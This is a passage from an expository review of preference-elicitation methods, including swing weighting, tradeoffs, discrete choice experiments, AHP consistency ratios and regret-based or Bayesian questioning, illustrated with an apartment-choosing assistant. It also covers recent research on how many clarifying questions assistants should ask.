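Some evidence suggests that both methods flatten weights. Rezaei earlier asked people to use them to estimate quantities from a graphic, whose correct values he knew. Both methods overstated the small quantities and understated the large ones. But estimating quantities is a different task from judging what one wants, and Rezaei and colleagues warn against generalising too far from it.

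The students in Tehran also used Rezaei's best-worst method, in which people compare the most important criterion with all the others, and all the others with the least important one. Among the 84 students whose top and bottom criteria matched across all three methods, it gave the top criterion an average weight of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for SMART and 0.37 for swing weighting. The researchers take the wider spread as a sign that the two opposite anchors cancel out. But the method uses a 1 to 9 scale, and a similar scale had stretched the ratios in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment. Nobody knew the students' true weights, so we can't tell from the results whether the method removed an error or added one.

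The tradeoff procedure avoids scores, but the choice of reference criterion can still shift the weights. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people in six European countries to choose an apartment by rent, distance to work and distance to a shopping centre. Each person filled in missing levels to make pairs of apartments equally good. The researchers then calculated the weights once from comparisons with the person's most important criterion and once from comparisons with the least important.

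| Average weight | Most important criterion as reference | Least important criterion as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Middle | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Least important | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The suggested explanation is that people start from the worst level of the criterion they are adjusting and stop too soon. In the apartment example, the assistant asks what rent with a 55-minute commute would be as good as €1,500 with a 15-minute commute. The right answer is €1,020. A user who works down from €1,500 and stops at €1,100 understates the value of the shorter commute, because that answer implies that saving €400 would make up for the longer commute, when it would take €480.

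With size as the reference, the assistant asks what cut in the commute would be worth as much as going from 40 m² to 70 m². The right answer is a cut from 55 minutes to 45. A user who stops at 47 overstates the commute's value, because the answer treats an eight-minute cut as worth what a ten-minute cut is worth. If the user compares rent and size correctly in both cases, the commute's weight is 0.36 with rent as the reference and 0.45 with size as the reference. The assistant recommends A from the first set of answers and B from the second.

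Sun and colleagues also tested whether the differences mattered for decisions. They generated 100 sets of five apartments in which none dominated another, and ranked each set with both versions of every participant's weights. The rank correlation averaged 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. This means the two versions disagreed, on average, about the order of one or two of the ten pairs in each set.

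The experiment did not vary the starting level, so it supports anchoring only indirectly. Random error might also contribute, because when the least important criterion is the reference, the calculation divides by the user's answer, and dividing by a number that is sometimes too small and sometimes too large tends to raise the average result. Whatever the cause, an assistant that always matches against rent will probably get different weights than one that matches against size. One proposed remedy is the best-worst tradeoff method, which combines both sets of comparisons.

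### Points compared with choices

The largest reported gap in weights is between swing weighting and discrete choice experiments. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, and a statistical model estimates the weights that best explain their choices. Health researchers use these experiments to find out what patients want from treatments and devices.

In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) had 459 Dutch adults with diabetes evaluate glucose monitors by both methods. The monitors differed on seven criteria, including monthly cost, precision and the number of fingerpricks a day. In the discrete choice experiment, each patient saw 12 pairs of devices, picked one from each pair and then said whether they would prefer it to an ordinary fingerprick test.

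Cost ranked first and precision second under both methods. The swing weights were close to equal, ranging from 0.17 for cost to 0.12 for alarms, so the most important criterion had only 1.4 times the weight of the least important. In the choice results, it had 14.9 times the weight. The researchers concluded that choices were more informative.

Much of this gap may come from how the patients' answers were combined. The swing weights are averages of each patient's shares. If one patient gives cost 0.8 and precision 0.2, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, although neither patient weights them equally. The 14.9 came from the average coefficients of the choice model. A coefficient measures how strongly a criterion affects choices, so patients who reacted sharply to cost pulled the average up, whereas every patient's points counted equally in the swing weights.

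Averaging can hide how unevenly each patient weights the criteria. Whichello and colleagues also calculated rank-order-centroid weights from each patient's ranking of the swings. With seven criteria, that formula always makes the first weight about 18 times the last, yet after averaging, the highest weight was only about 1.5 times the lowest. This shows that averaging can produce even weights on its own, because patients ranked the criteria differently, although the researchers took it as confirmation that swing weighting itself produces them.

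The published standard deviations support the same conclusion. They average about 0.11 both for the weights from points and for the weights from rankings. Since each patient's weights must sum to 1, similar standard deviations around similar averages mean that the two kinds of weights were, on average, about equally uneven within individual patients. A minority could still have given nearly all their points to one criterion while many others gave nearly equal points. Over 55 per cent of patients did give at least two criteria the same number of points.

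For some criteria, the ranges also differed between the methods. For example, the swing question went from four fingerpricks a day to none, while the devices in the choices required two or none. Fingerpricks should therefore have had more weight in the swing method, even if patients answered perfectly. But this doesn't explain the 14.9, which compares cost with the type of glucose information, two criteria whose ranges were the same in both methods.

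Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*. They asked 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium to weigh the chance of surviving five years, which ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, against tiredness, skin problems, hair loss and how they received the treatment. For both methods, they used the same ranges and calculated weights for each patient before averaging, although the individual weights from the choice experiment still relied partly on the group's results.

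| Average weight | Italy, choices | Italy, swing points | Belgium, choices | Belgium, swing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Extreme tiredness | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Lasting skin problems | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Hair loss | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| How the treatment is given | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

A large gap remains here, and disagreement between patients can explain little of it. The average rank-order-centroid weight for survival was 0.43 in Italy. With five criteria, the highest weight the formula can give is 0.46, so nearly everyone must have ranked survival first. With points, Italian patients on average rated the other four improvements about half as valuable as the survival improvement, whereas the choices implied that they were worth about a seventh as much.

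One likely reason is equalising bias, the tendency to give criteria weights that are too similar. When patients score each swing separately, they can give hair loss 60 points without taking any away from survival. Survival's share shrinks only afterwards, when the researcher divides each score by the total. Veldwijk and colleagues tried a version in which patients divided a fixed 100 points, and the weights came closer to those from the choices. Only 14 patients took part, so this result is tentative. Whichello and colleagues decided against a fixed total in their study because they thought it would be too much work with seven criteria.

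People with diabetes rated the choice exercise easier to understand than swing weighting, by 4.7 to 3.9 on a six-point scale, and fewer of them dropped out during it (101 compared with 165). The cancer patients found both methods about equally easy. Both research teams ended up favouring the choice exercise.

An assistant, however, usually has one user, and a dozen choices from one person are too few to estimate weights for seven criteria without other people's data. Swing weighting produces a complete set of weights for an individual, although those weights may be too close to equal.

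### Why choices favour the leading criterion

The comparison with choices doesn't settle the matter, because choices are also biased and don't reveal people's true weights. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, showed that people favour the most important criterion more when they choose between options than when they match them by adjusting one option until it is as good as the other. This prominence effect explains why choices and matching answers disagreed so sharply in Slovic's highway-safety problem.

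A common explanation is that choosing and matching encourage different ways of thinking. A person choosing between two options needs only a reason to prefer one, and an advantage on the most important criterion is a reason that's easy to find and defend. Matching requires the person to work out how much of one criterion makes up for a given amount of the other, so they pay more attention to the figures.

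*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that the prominence effect extends to other kinds of questions. People favoured the option that was better on the most important criterion more often when choosing, or when saying how strongly they preferred one option, than when matching or putting a monetary value on the options. Ratings fell in between. The paper concludes that the prominence effect is a general difference between qualitative and quantitative tasks.

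An assistant that replaces the tradeoff procedure with a series of choices to make it easier can therefore change the weights. Suppose the apartment hunter says that €1,020 with a 55-minute commute is exactly as good as €1,500 with a 15-minute one. If the assistant then asks the user to choose between the two, the user should have no preference, but the prominence effect makes the cheaper one more likely to be chosen because rent matters most to the user. A user who keeps choosing the cheaper apartment until its rent reaches €1,100 has valued the 40 minutes at €400 a month instead of €480. If size is valued as before, this changes the recommendation from B to A.

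The effect may also have contributed to the gap among the cancer patients. Survival was the leading criterion for almost all of them, so the choices may have exaggerated its weight while the points understated it. The study cannot separate these errors. If people overweight the leading criterion when choosing, the weights that best predict their choices will overweight it too, so good predictions, like those in Schoemaker and Waid's test, don't prove that the weights are right.

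### Whether any method will do

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that, because the methods share the same theory, practitioners can use whichever they like, provided they know about response-scale effects and use more than one method to find inconsistencies. They would rather see research on how people use numbers than a continued search for the best procedure.

Others, such as Morton, reject some questions altogether, including importance ratings with no stated range. Borcherding and colleagues go further and doubt the usefulness of ratio and swing weights, even though these methods gave consistent answers. They recommend the tradeoff procedure, with an analyst to help people resolve contradictions, together with pricing out.

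These positions are closer than they seem on importance ratings. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen told participants the ranges in every method except two versions of the analytic hierarchy process, and they define an attribute's weight in terms of its range. Their advice to use any method therefore does not support asking "How important is price?" and treating the reply as a weight. Fischer's finding that direct ratings hardly respond to ranges is a good reason to avoid that question, even as one of several.

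The main disagreement is about how much a cross-check can reveal, since two methods can agree by sharing an error. In Borcherding's experiment, the ratio and swing weights resembled each other more than any other pair did, but neither set matched the managers' weights well. If SMART and swing both make a user's weights too even, their agreement will make the assistant more confident in the wrong weights.

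A check is more useful when the user has to give a different kind of answer. Suppose the apartment hunter has scored the swings 100, 80 and 50, which would lead the assistant to recommend C. The assistant can point out that a score of 50 for size implies they would pay €300 a month for 30 extra square metres. The user may reply that they would pay at most €120, which lowers the score to 20 and changes the recommendation to B. Prices are not necessarily more accurate, since pricing out was the outlier among Borcherding's methods. If the user stands by both answers, the assistant has no grounds for calling either the true weight, but it can say that the first leads to C and the second to B.

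## Choosing how many questions to ask

Asking for the same weights in two ways can expose a mistake, but it roughly doubles the user's work. Questions take time and effort, and some people give up before the end. An assistant has to weigh this elicitation burden against the regret that further questions might prevent.

### How the count grows

The table shows how many answers each procedure needs for n criteria. A ranking counts as n − 1 answers, because the user picks the best swing, then the next best, until only one is left.

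| Procedure | Answers | 3 criteria | 5 criteria | 8 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only, or pricing out | n − 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Direct rating, or tradeoffs with typed amounts | n | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| SMART or swing weighting | 2(n − 1) | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Analytic hierarchy process | n(n − 1)/2 | 3 | 10 | 28 |
| Tradeoffs, with four choices to find each amount | 4(n − 1) + 1 | 9 | 17 | 29 |
| Even swaps among ten options | 9(n − 1) | 18 | 36 | 63 |

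Most of these counts rise in proportion to the number of criteria, n, but the count for the analytic hierarchy process rises with n². Every method except even swaps may also need questions about the user's value functions. If the assistant doesn't assume these functions are linear, asking for one midpoint per criterion adds n questions.

The number of answers is only a rough guide to the burden, because the difficulty of the questions seems to drive people away at least as much as their number. In the glucose-monitor study by Whichello and colleagues, patients gave 24 answers in the choice exercise, while swing weighting for seven criteria takes about 12. But more people dropped out during swing weighting.

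Researchers who design question-asking systems usually assume how much each question burdens the user instead of measuring it. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) treat a question as being as bad for the user as one wrong guess about their preferences, then use 0.3 of a wrong guess in a test with real data. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) penalize words once a message exceeds a set length. We can't tell from either approach how many questions a person looking for an apartment would tolerate.

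When money is one of the criteria, an assistant can compare the time a question takes with the money it could save. If a question takes the user 20 seconds and could prevent a loss of €30 a month, it is almost certainly worth asking. If it could save only €1 a month, many people would rather see the recommendation.

### The case for rough weights

The least demanding approach is to ask for no weights and treat every criterion equally. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) is its best-known defence. Dawes used psychology graduate students' test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college to predict how professors would later rate them. Predictions that weighted the three equally had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for weights fitted by regression and tested on new data, and 0.19 for the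 admissions committee's own ratings, although Dawes could make the comparison with the committee for only 23 of the 111 students.

Fitted weights did worse partly because they are unstable in small samples. According to Dawes, a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before its weights beat equal ones. He also argued that people are good at identifying which factors matter but bad at combining them, so a simple formula can improve on their judgment even when its weights are crude.

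McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepted the mathematics of equal weighting but denied that it applies to choosing among options. Equal weights predict well when the criteria tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and grades do. Even when two criteria are unrelated and one deserves three times the weight of the other, equally weighted scores correlate at 0.89 with correctly weighted ones.

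In a difficult choice, the criteria conflict. Once an assistant has removed the dominated options, each remaining option is worse than each of its rivals on some criterion. In the apartment example, the values for rent and commute have a correlation of −0.96. Equal weights rank the apartments C, B, A, while the user ranks them B, A, C. The two sets of scores have a correlation of −0.89, so equal weights are misleading here.

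McClelland also pointed out that a correlation across all options is the wrong test, because the person will take only one of them. He therefore measured the chosen option's score as a share of the best available score. In his main illustration, options lie along a quarter circle, so a gain on one criterion means giving up little of the other at first, then more and more. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option scores 0.79. Using equal weights leads to a compromise that scores 0.71, a loss of 10 per cent. Reversing the weights leads to an option that scores 0.47, a loss of 40 per cent.

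Losses were similar in real decisions. The Automobile Club of Southern California had weighted 11 criteria for judging cars. Under those weights, the best of 24 cars scored 68, while the car chosen using equal weights scored 59. Using weights based only on the club's ranking of the criteria led to the best car.

Dawes and McClelland both discussed how the Denver police chose handgun ammunition, a decision that traded off the power to stop an attacker against the risk of killing him. Dawes used it to illustrate equal weighting. McClelland found that only three of the 80 bullets could score highest, whatever the weights. Equal weights did reasonably well if stopping power deserved up to about 0.6 of the weight, but if it deserved 0.7, they achieved only 65 per cent of the best available score. Such percentages depend on where each scale has its zero, so they are only a rough guide to how much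 is lost by using equal weights.

McClelland's results give more support to asking for a ranking. With moderate tradeoffs and a true weight of 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95 per cent of the best score. A ranking also cuts the apartment hunter's loss from €96 a month with equal weights to €36.

More precise questions help only if people can answer them accurately enough. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people whose answers contained random errors, and found that weights based on ratios beat weights based on rankings at some levels of error. The simulation assumed that the errors had no consistent direction, but real answers often make the weights too even, which can distort a score without changing the ranking.

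### Narrowing the worst case

An assistant can start with a ranking and then ask for more detail only where it could change the recommendation. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010) give two reasons to stop before the weights are fully known: a good decision often needs little information, and some information isn't worth the effort to get.

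Their method keeps a set W of all the weights that fit the user's answers so far. The maximum regret of an option x is the most the user could lose by taking it:

MR(x, W) = max [v(x′; w) − v(x; w)]

The maximum covers every weight vector w in W and every rival option x′. The assistant then

1. works out the maximum regret of each option;
2. takes the option with the smallest maximum regret as its provisional recommendation;
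3. works out, for each question it might ask, how large that smallest regret would be after each possible answer;
4. asks the question whose less helpful answer leaves the smallest regret, and removes the weights that conflict with the user's reply;
5. repeats the process until the remaining regret is small enough to accept.

The apartment hunter ranks rent first, the commute second and size third. The weights that fit this ranking form a triangle, and the rank-order-centroid formula gives the weights at its center. An option's regret is always greatest at a corner, so the assistant needs to check only the three sets of weights at the corners.

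| Weights (rent, commute, size) | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 0.167 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A is the safest choice so far. In the worst case, the user values all three swings equally and A is worth €300 a month less than C.

The assistant now compares two questions it could ask next. The table gives the smallest maximum regret after each answer and the apartment that achieves it.

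| Question | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the full commute improvement worth more than €400 a month? | 0.15 (B) | 0 (A) |
| Are 30 extra m² worth more than €150 a month? | 0.167 (A) | 0.125 (A) |

The commute question is better. A "no" would prove that A is the best apartment under every remaining set of weights, so the assistant could stop. This user values the improvement at €480 and says "yes", which makes B the safest choice, with a maximum regret of 0.15.

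C would still be better than B if size matters as much as rent. Another question about the commute might not rule that out. If the assistant asked whether the better commute is worth more than €500, a "yes" would leave the maximum regret at 0.15. Asking about size instead limits it to 0.109, whatever the answer. The user values the extra space at €120 and answers "no", which reduces B's maximum regret to 0.026.

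That remaining regret arises if the commute improvement is worth €400 and the extra space €150. A would then be better than B by €30 a month. The assistant could recommend B now, or ask whether the commute improvement is worth more than €440. If the user says yes, B is certain to be best. Since €30 a month comes to €360 over a year's lease, one more easy question seems reasonable.

The user has ranked three swings and answered two yes-or-no questions, which is at least as many answers as swing weighting takes. These answers are easier to give, though, because the user never has to produce a number. With more criteria, the assistant can ask fewer questions by skipping any criterion whose weight could not change the choice. According to *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, the centroid method can also use partial information beyond a ranking. Averaging the four corners of the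 remaining region gives weights of about 0.52, 0.42 and 0.06, which also favour B.

Testing every possible question takes too long when there are many options. Boutilier and colleagues describe the shortcut of asking about the option that is currently safest and the option it compares worst against. After the first answer, those are B and C, and C's main advantage is its size.

A system can also ask fewer questions about words whose meaning varies between users. One car buyer may use "safe" to mean air bags and child restraints, and another to mean good brakes. The system could ask for a full definition before asking about tradeoffs, but many of those questions might be unnecessary. If a tenant's idea of a "safe area" includes street lighting, and no well-lit street has an apartment in their price range, the system doesn't need the rest of the definition.

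### Allowing for mistaken answers

The regret method treats every answer as certain. If the user had wrongly said "no" to the €400 question, the assistant would have discarded the true weights, calculated a regret of zero for A and stopped. This mistake is plausible because the question is in effect a choice between a cheaper apartment and a closer one, and people tend to favour the most important criterion when they choose.

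A probabilistic method lets the assistant doubt an answer. It begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible set of weights before the user has answered. It also needs a model of how often people give the wrong answer. In the common logistic model, the chance that a user agrees to pay a price p for an improvement that is really worth V to them is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V − p)/τ))

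The number τ sets how erratic the answers are. If V equals p, the chance is 50 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the gap grows. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each set of weights:

P(weights | answer) ∝ P(answer | weights) × P(weights)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the assistant multiplies the two terms for each set of weights and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the assistant already knows that the extra space is worth €120 a month to the user, and thinks the full commute improvement is worth €240, €480 or €600. With τ set at €60, it asks whether the user would pay €360 a month for the full commute improvement, and the user says yes.

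| Value of the commute improvement | Probability before | Chance of "yes" | Probability after "yes" | B's advantage over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €240 | 55% | 12% | 14% | −€144 |
| €480 | 30% | 88% | 55% | €36 |
| €600 | 15% | 98% | 31% | €126 |

Before the user answers, A is better than B by about €50 a month on average. After the answer, B is better by about €39, so the assistant switches its recommendation to B. It still allows a 14 per cent chance that the user values the commute at only €240.

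The system can use the same arithmetic to infer weights from the user's choices, without asking for any amounts. If the user saw the two listings and picked B over A, the three probabilities would become about 12, 52 and 36 per cent, close to the result of the direct question.

The assistant can also calculate a question's value before asking it. This is the expected value of the best recommendation after the answer, minus the expected value of the best recommendation now. Here there is a 48 per cent chance of a "yes", which would lead to a switch worth €39 a month on average. Since a "no" would leave A in place and gain nothing, the question is worth about €19 a month.

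Even an informative question is not worth asking if no answer would change the recommendation. After the "yes", the assistant could ask whether the commute improvement is worth more than €540, which would help to distinguish €480 from €600. But B would remain the better choice on average after either answer, so the user would gain nothing from the effort of answering.

The results depend on the prior and τ, and both are guesses for a new user. If the assistant had given €240 a probability of 90 per cent, it would still have recommended A after the "yes".

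### When to stop

Some systems stop after a fixed number of questions, whatever the answers. This limits the time the user spends, but it doesn't account for whether the choice is already clear.

Other systems stop asking questions when their confidence in an answer is high enough. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested CUP, a shopping and film assistant that had to find one target item among 300. CUP commits to an item when its probability is at least 80 per cent and little uncertainty remains overall. It also commits when only two candidates are left, or after five turns. With three small language models, CUP found the target in 82 to 93 per cent of conversations, in about four turns on average.

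Asking until the assistant is confident suits a search for one right item, but it can prolong a choice between tradeoffs. If two apartments are worth nearly the same to the user, the assistant may ask many questions and still be unsure which is better, even though the difference hardly matters. Stopping once the possible regret is low enough avoids this. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006) proposes asking only until a nearly optimal decision is possible, and *Preference-Based Search Using Example-Critiquing* (2011) describes earlier work that used the maximum possible regret to decide when to stop.

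REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, asks a question only if the expected result of asking, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is better than the expected result of acting immediately. A language model proposes several things the user might want, gives each a weight, and simulates possible answers to a question.

REVOIR was tested on household tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as making an omelette for someone who has not mentioned that they prefer non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Without those examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as a system that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

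REVOIR also responds to how easily the user can correct a mistake. In a separate question-answering test, it asked fewer questions when simulated users could reject a wrong answer and explain what they had meant, because a correction supplies similar information to an answer. The other methods in that comparison asked more. By the same reasoning, an apartment assistant can show a provisional shortlist early, since the user can easily object to it, but should ask more questions before helping the user sign a lease.

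REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together. The ordinary reasoning models in the study generally asked fewer questions when given more time to think, and their answers did not reliably improve.

### How much the questions add

In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) built and tested a system that infers a tenant's preferences from their choices between pairs of rental homes. A neural network compresses the 12 features describing each home into six numbers so that the system has less to learn. After each choice, the system updates its estimate and selects the next pair.

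The researchers tried three ways of setting the system's initial feature weights. In two of them, a language model first interviewed the tenant. It then either set the weights itself or only ranked the features, and a program drew random weights that favoured the higher-ranked ones. The third used the same fixed weights for everyone. The tenants, played by a language model, then made 25 choices. The researchers checked how many pairs of homes, from a set of 50 in Madrid, the system could rank in the same order as the tenant.

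| Starting weights | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Language model sets the weights | 48.8% |
| Same fixed weights for everyone | 60.5% |
| Language model ranks the features | 61.3% |

When the language model set the weights, the system did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even after 25 choices. The researchers suggest that it began with too much confidence in the wrong weights. Ranking worked much better, but its lead over the fixed weights was well within the 2.4-point margin of error.

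These gains are small for 25 answers, given that swing weighting for 12 criteria would take 22. But the simulated tenants make the result hard to interpret. A small 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, played most of them, and its choices were not fully consistent, so no system could have predicted them all. There were only four types of tenant, and the researchers think the fixed weights did well because they favoured low prices, which all four types probably wanted.

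Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, reduced the number of questions by first learning from other users which preferences tend to go together. Their system, CAPE, handles preferences about explanations, such as how formal or detailed they should be. If a new user dislikes a conversational tone, CAPE treats them as more likely to want formal definitions and asks about those next.

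After five questions, CAPE's explanations got 80.8 per cent of the way from a generic response to one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the final result of each conversation got 68.5 per cent of the way. A system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences got about 75.5 per cent of the way on average. CAPE's five questions therefore added about five points, and the trained model would have done better to assume average preferences than to ask questions.

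Choosing questions adaptively mattered less than knowing which preferences tend to occur together. Five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones when the system had that knowledge. Without it, the system stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. Bose and colleagues also cite a finding that when leading models tried to elicit preferences, 29 per cent of the attempts produced responses that fit the user worse than a generic answer.

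The comparison with average preferences may not carry over to apartments. CAPE's users cared about only two to four of the criteria for each task, and the score measures how well an explanation suits them, not what they would give up on one criterion to gain on another. Like the other 2026 systems described here, CAPE was tested on simulated users, who don't get bored or leave.

### Who loses when the system infers

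Average preferences can serve most people well and still fail the same minority every time. Park and colleagues show this with a model in which users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, apart from some individual variation. The system asks about k of a user's n preferences and guesses the rest. The user's benefit is

U = n − ck − B

where c is the cost of a question and B is the number of wrong guesses. If one group is much larger, the system can often maximise the average benefit by asking nothing and guessing that everybody belongs to it. The larger group saves time, and members of the smaller one rarely get what they want.

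The researchers then used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, counting each person's top two as liked. With a question cost of 0.3, asking about four kinds gave the highest average benefit. The best number rose to nine when they gave extra weight to the people who did worst, and to all ten when they increased that weight further.

Asking more questions is not always fairer. In the theoretical version, answering a question is as bad for the user as a wrong guess, so a user who answers everything ends up with no net benefit. It can then be best to ask nothing if the worst-off users are given very high priority. The number of questions that is fairest therefore depends on how much each question burdens the user, which is the same for everyone in the model.

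The apartment ranking shows how a well-chosen question can limit this conflict. If all the weights that fit the ranking are equally likely, an assistant that recommends A without asking more is wrong for 26 per cent of users. If it asks the €400 question first, about 69 per cent of users would truthfully say "no", and A is right for all of them. Only the 31 per cent who say "yes" need to answer anything more, because A is wrong for most of them.

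## Checking the answers for consistency

An assistant that asks only enough questions to calculate the weights cannot detect a mistake in the answers. With n criteria, n − 1 tradeoff answers and the rule that the weights sum to 1 determine every weight, so almost any answers produce a complete set. Checking for consistency requires at least one more answer. *Best-worst Tradeoff method* (Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei, 2022) notes that the classic textbook on the tradeoff procedure recommends extra questions but does not specify how many or which ones, and that analysts often skip the check.

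An assistant can reject a few answers without comparing them with others. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's job experiment, 35 of 373 people gave a tradeoff answer that made a criterion worthless. For example, salary would be worthless to someone who said that a job with the highest salary and the worst career prospects is no better than a job with the worst of both. Sun and colleagues dropped 68 of the 404 people who finished their apartment questionnaire because those people gave values outside the stated ranges or the same value for every midpoint. Software can catch these answers immediately and ask again.

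### The product test

The apartment hunter's first two answers were that the rent swing is worth 1.25 times the commute swing and 5 times the size swing. The commute swing must then be worth 4 times the size swing, because

(rent ÷ commute) × (commute ÷ size) = rent ÷ size
1.25 × 4 = 5

The commute swing is 40 minutes, so 30 extra square metres should be worth 10 minutes. To test this, the assistant asks the user how much shorter the commute would have to be to be worth as much as the extra space.

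If the user says 20 minutes, the commute swing is worth only twice the size swing, and 1.25 × 2 is 2.5 instead of 5. The user has valued the extra space at €240 a month in this answer (20 minutes at €12 each) and at €120 a month in another.

The test shows that the three answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. Any two answers are enough to calculate the weights, so the assistant can leave out each answer in turn and see which apartment ranks first.

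| Answer left out | Weights (rent, commute, size) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra space is worth 20 minutes | 0.500, 0.400, 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.580 | 0.500 |
| Rent swing is worth 5 times the size swing | 0.455, 0.364, 0.182 | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.545 |
| Rent swing is worth 1.25 times the commute swing | 0.625, 0.250, 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.538 | 0.375 |

B is still the best choice if the mistake is in either answer about size, but A is better by €144 a month if the mistake is in the comparison of rent and commute. The conflict is therefore worth raising with the user. If B had been the best choice in all three rows, the assistant could have skipped the question.

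A user who is asked "Did you mean 10 minutes?" can resolve the inconsistency just by agreeing, so it is more neutral to repeat all three answers in the user's own units. The assistant could say, "You valued cutting your commute from 55 minutes to 15 at €480 a month, and 30 extra square metres at €120. You also said the extra space was worth 20 minutes off the commute, which would be €240. Would you change any of these?"

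### Saaty's consistency ratio

In the analytic hierarchy process, the user compares every pair of criteria, so there are always spare answers once there are three criteria or more. There is one spare answer with three criteria, six with five and 21 with eight. Saaty's consistency ratio summarises how well all the answers fit together:

consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)
consistency ratio = consistency index / random index

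Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons. You can find it from any row by multiplying each entry by the weight of the criterion in that column, adding up the results and dividing by the weight of the row's own criterion. It equals n if the answers agree perfectly and is larger if they conflict. The random index is the average consistency index of many tables filled in at random, and is about 0.58 for three criteria.

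The earlier table had ratios of 2 for rent to commute, 5 for rent to size and 4 for commute to size. Its largest eigenvalue is 3.025, so the consistency index is 0.025/2, or about 0.012, and the consistency ratio is about 0.02. Saaty considered consistency ratios up to 0.10 acceptable. These answers pass easily, but they led the assistant to recommend A when B was better.

Saaty chose the limit of 0.10 as a rule of thumb, according to *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page from Expert Choice, the software company he co-founded. He reasoned that people should be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent, but need some inconsistency to learn. Mulye (1996), in *Inconsistency Ratio and Prediction*, calls any ratio below 0.20 acceptable, while Bose (2025), in *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning*, gives a limit of 0.05 for tables of three or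 four items.

For short lists, even the strictest of these limits is lenient. The user who said 20 minutes has a ratio of just under 0.05. *Improvement of the Weights Due to Inconsistent Pairwise Comparisons in the AHP* classes a table with a conflict of the same size, a factor of two, as consistent. With three criteria, the ratio exceeds 0.10 only if the answers conflict by a factor of about 2.8 or more. A user could therefore value the same 30 square metres at both €120 and €330 a month and still pass the 0.10 limit.

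Saaty's method also combines conflicting answers into one set of weights. For this user, the weights are 0.53, 0.34 and 0.13, and A scores 0.60 to B's 0.56. If the 20 minutes was a mistake, a passing consistency ratio and a combined result would hide it and cost the user €36 a month.

Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, show that the ratio can also miss a contradiction in the order of the judgments. Their example includes four items, here called P, Q, R and S. The person's answers imply that P beats R by a larger ratio than Q beats S, and that R beats S by a larger ratio than P beats Q:

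P/R > Q/S and R/S > P/Q

Multiplying the two left sides gives P/S, and so does multiplying the two right sides, so P/S would have to be greater than itself. No weights can satisfy both conditions, yet the consistency ratio is only 0.03. Three other examples, for which suitable weights exist, have higher ratios of 0.05 to 0.08. Requiring such weights to exist may be too strict, since this takes every direct comparison at face value, while Saaty's method also uses what the other comparisons imply about the same pair. Still, the examples show that a lower ratio does not necessarily mean more coherent answers.

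Bose objects to the benchmark because tables filled in at random don't resemble the answers people give. He proposes looking at every group of three items and counting how often two of them swap places compared with the full ranking. He reports that this method classifies tables with 97 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for Saaty's ratio. However, he decided which simulated tables were consistent by grouping them on the same swaps, so the comparison was bound to favour his method. The method also can't help when there are only three criteria, because the only group of three is the whole table.

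Part of the inconsistency comes from the answer scale. *Consistency of decision-maker in pairwise-comparisons* notes that a fixed scale from 1 to 9 makes inconsistency very probable and that even simple cases can fail the product test. For example, a user who values rent at 3 times the commute and the commute at 4 times size should value rent at 12 times size, but the scale stops at 9. If an assistant questions this user about the conflict, it is asking them to correct a fault in the scale.

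### Asking from both ends

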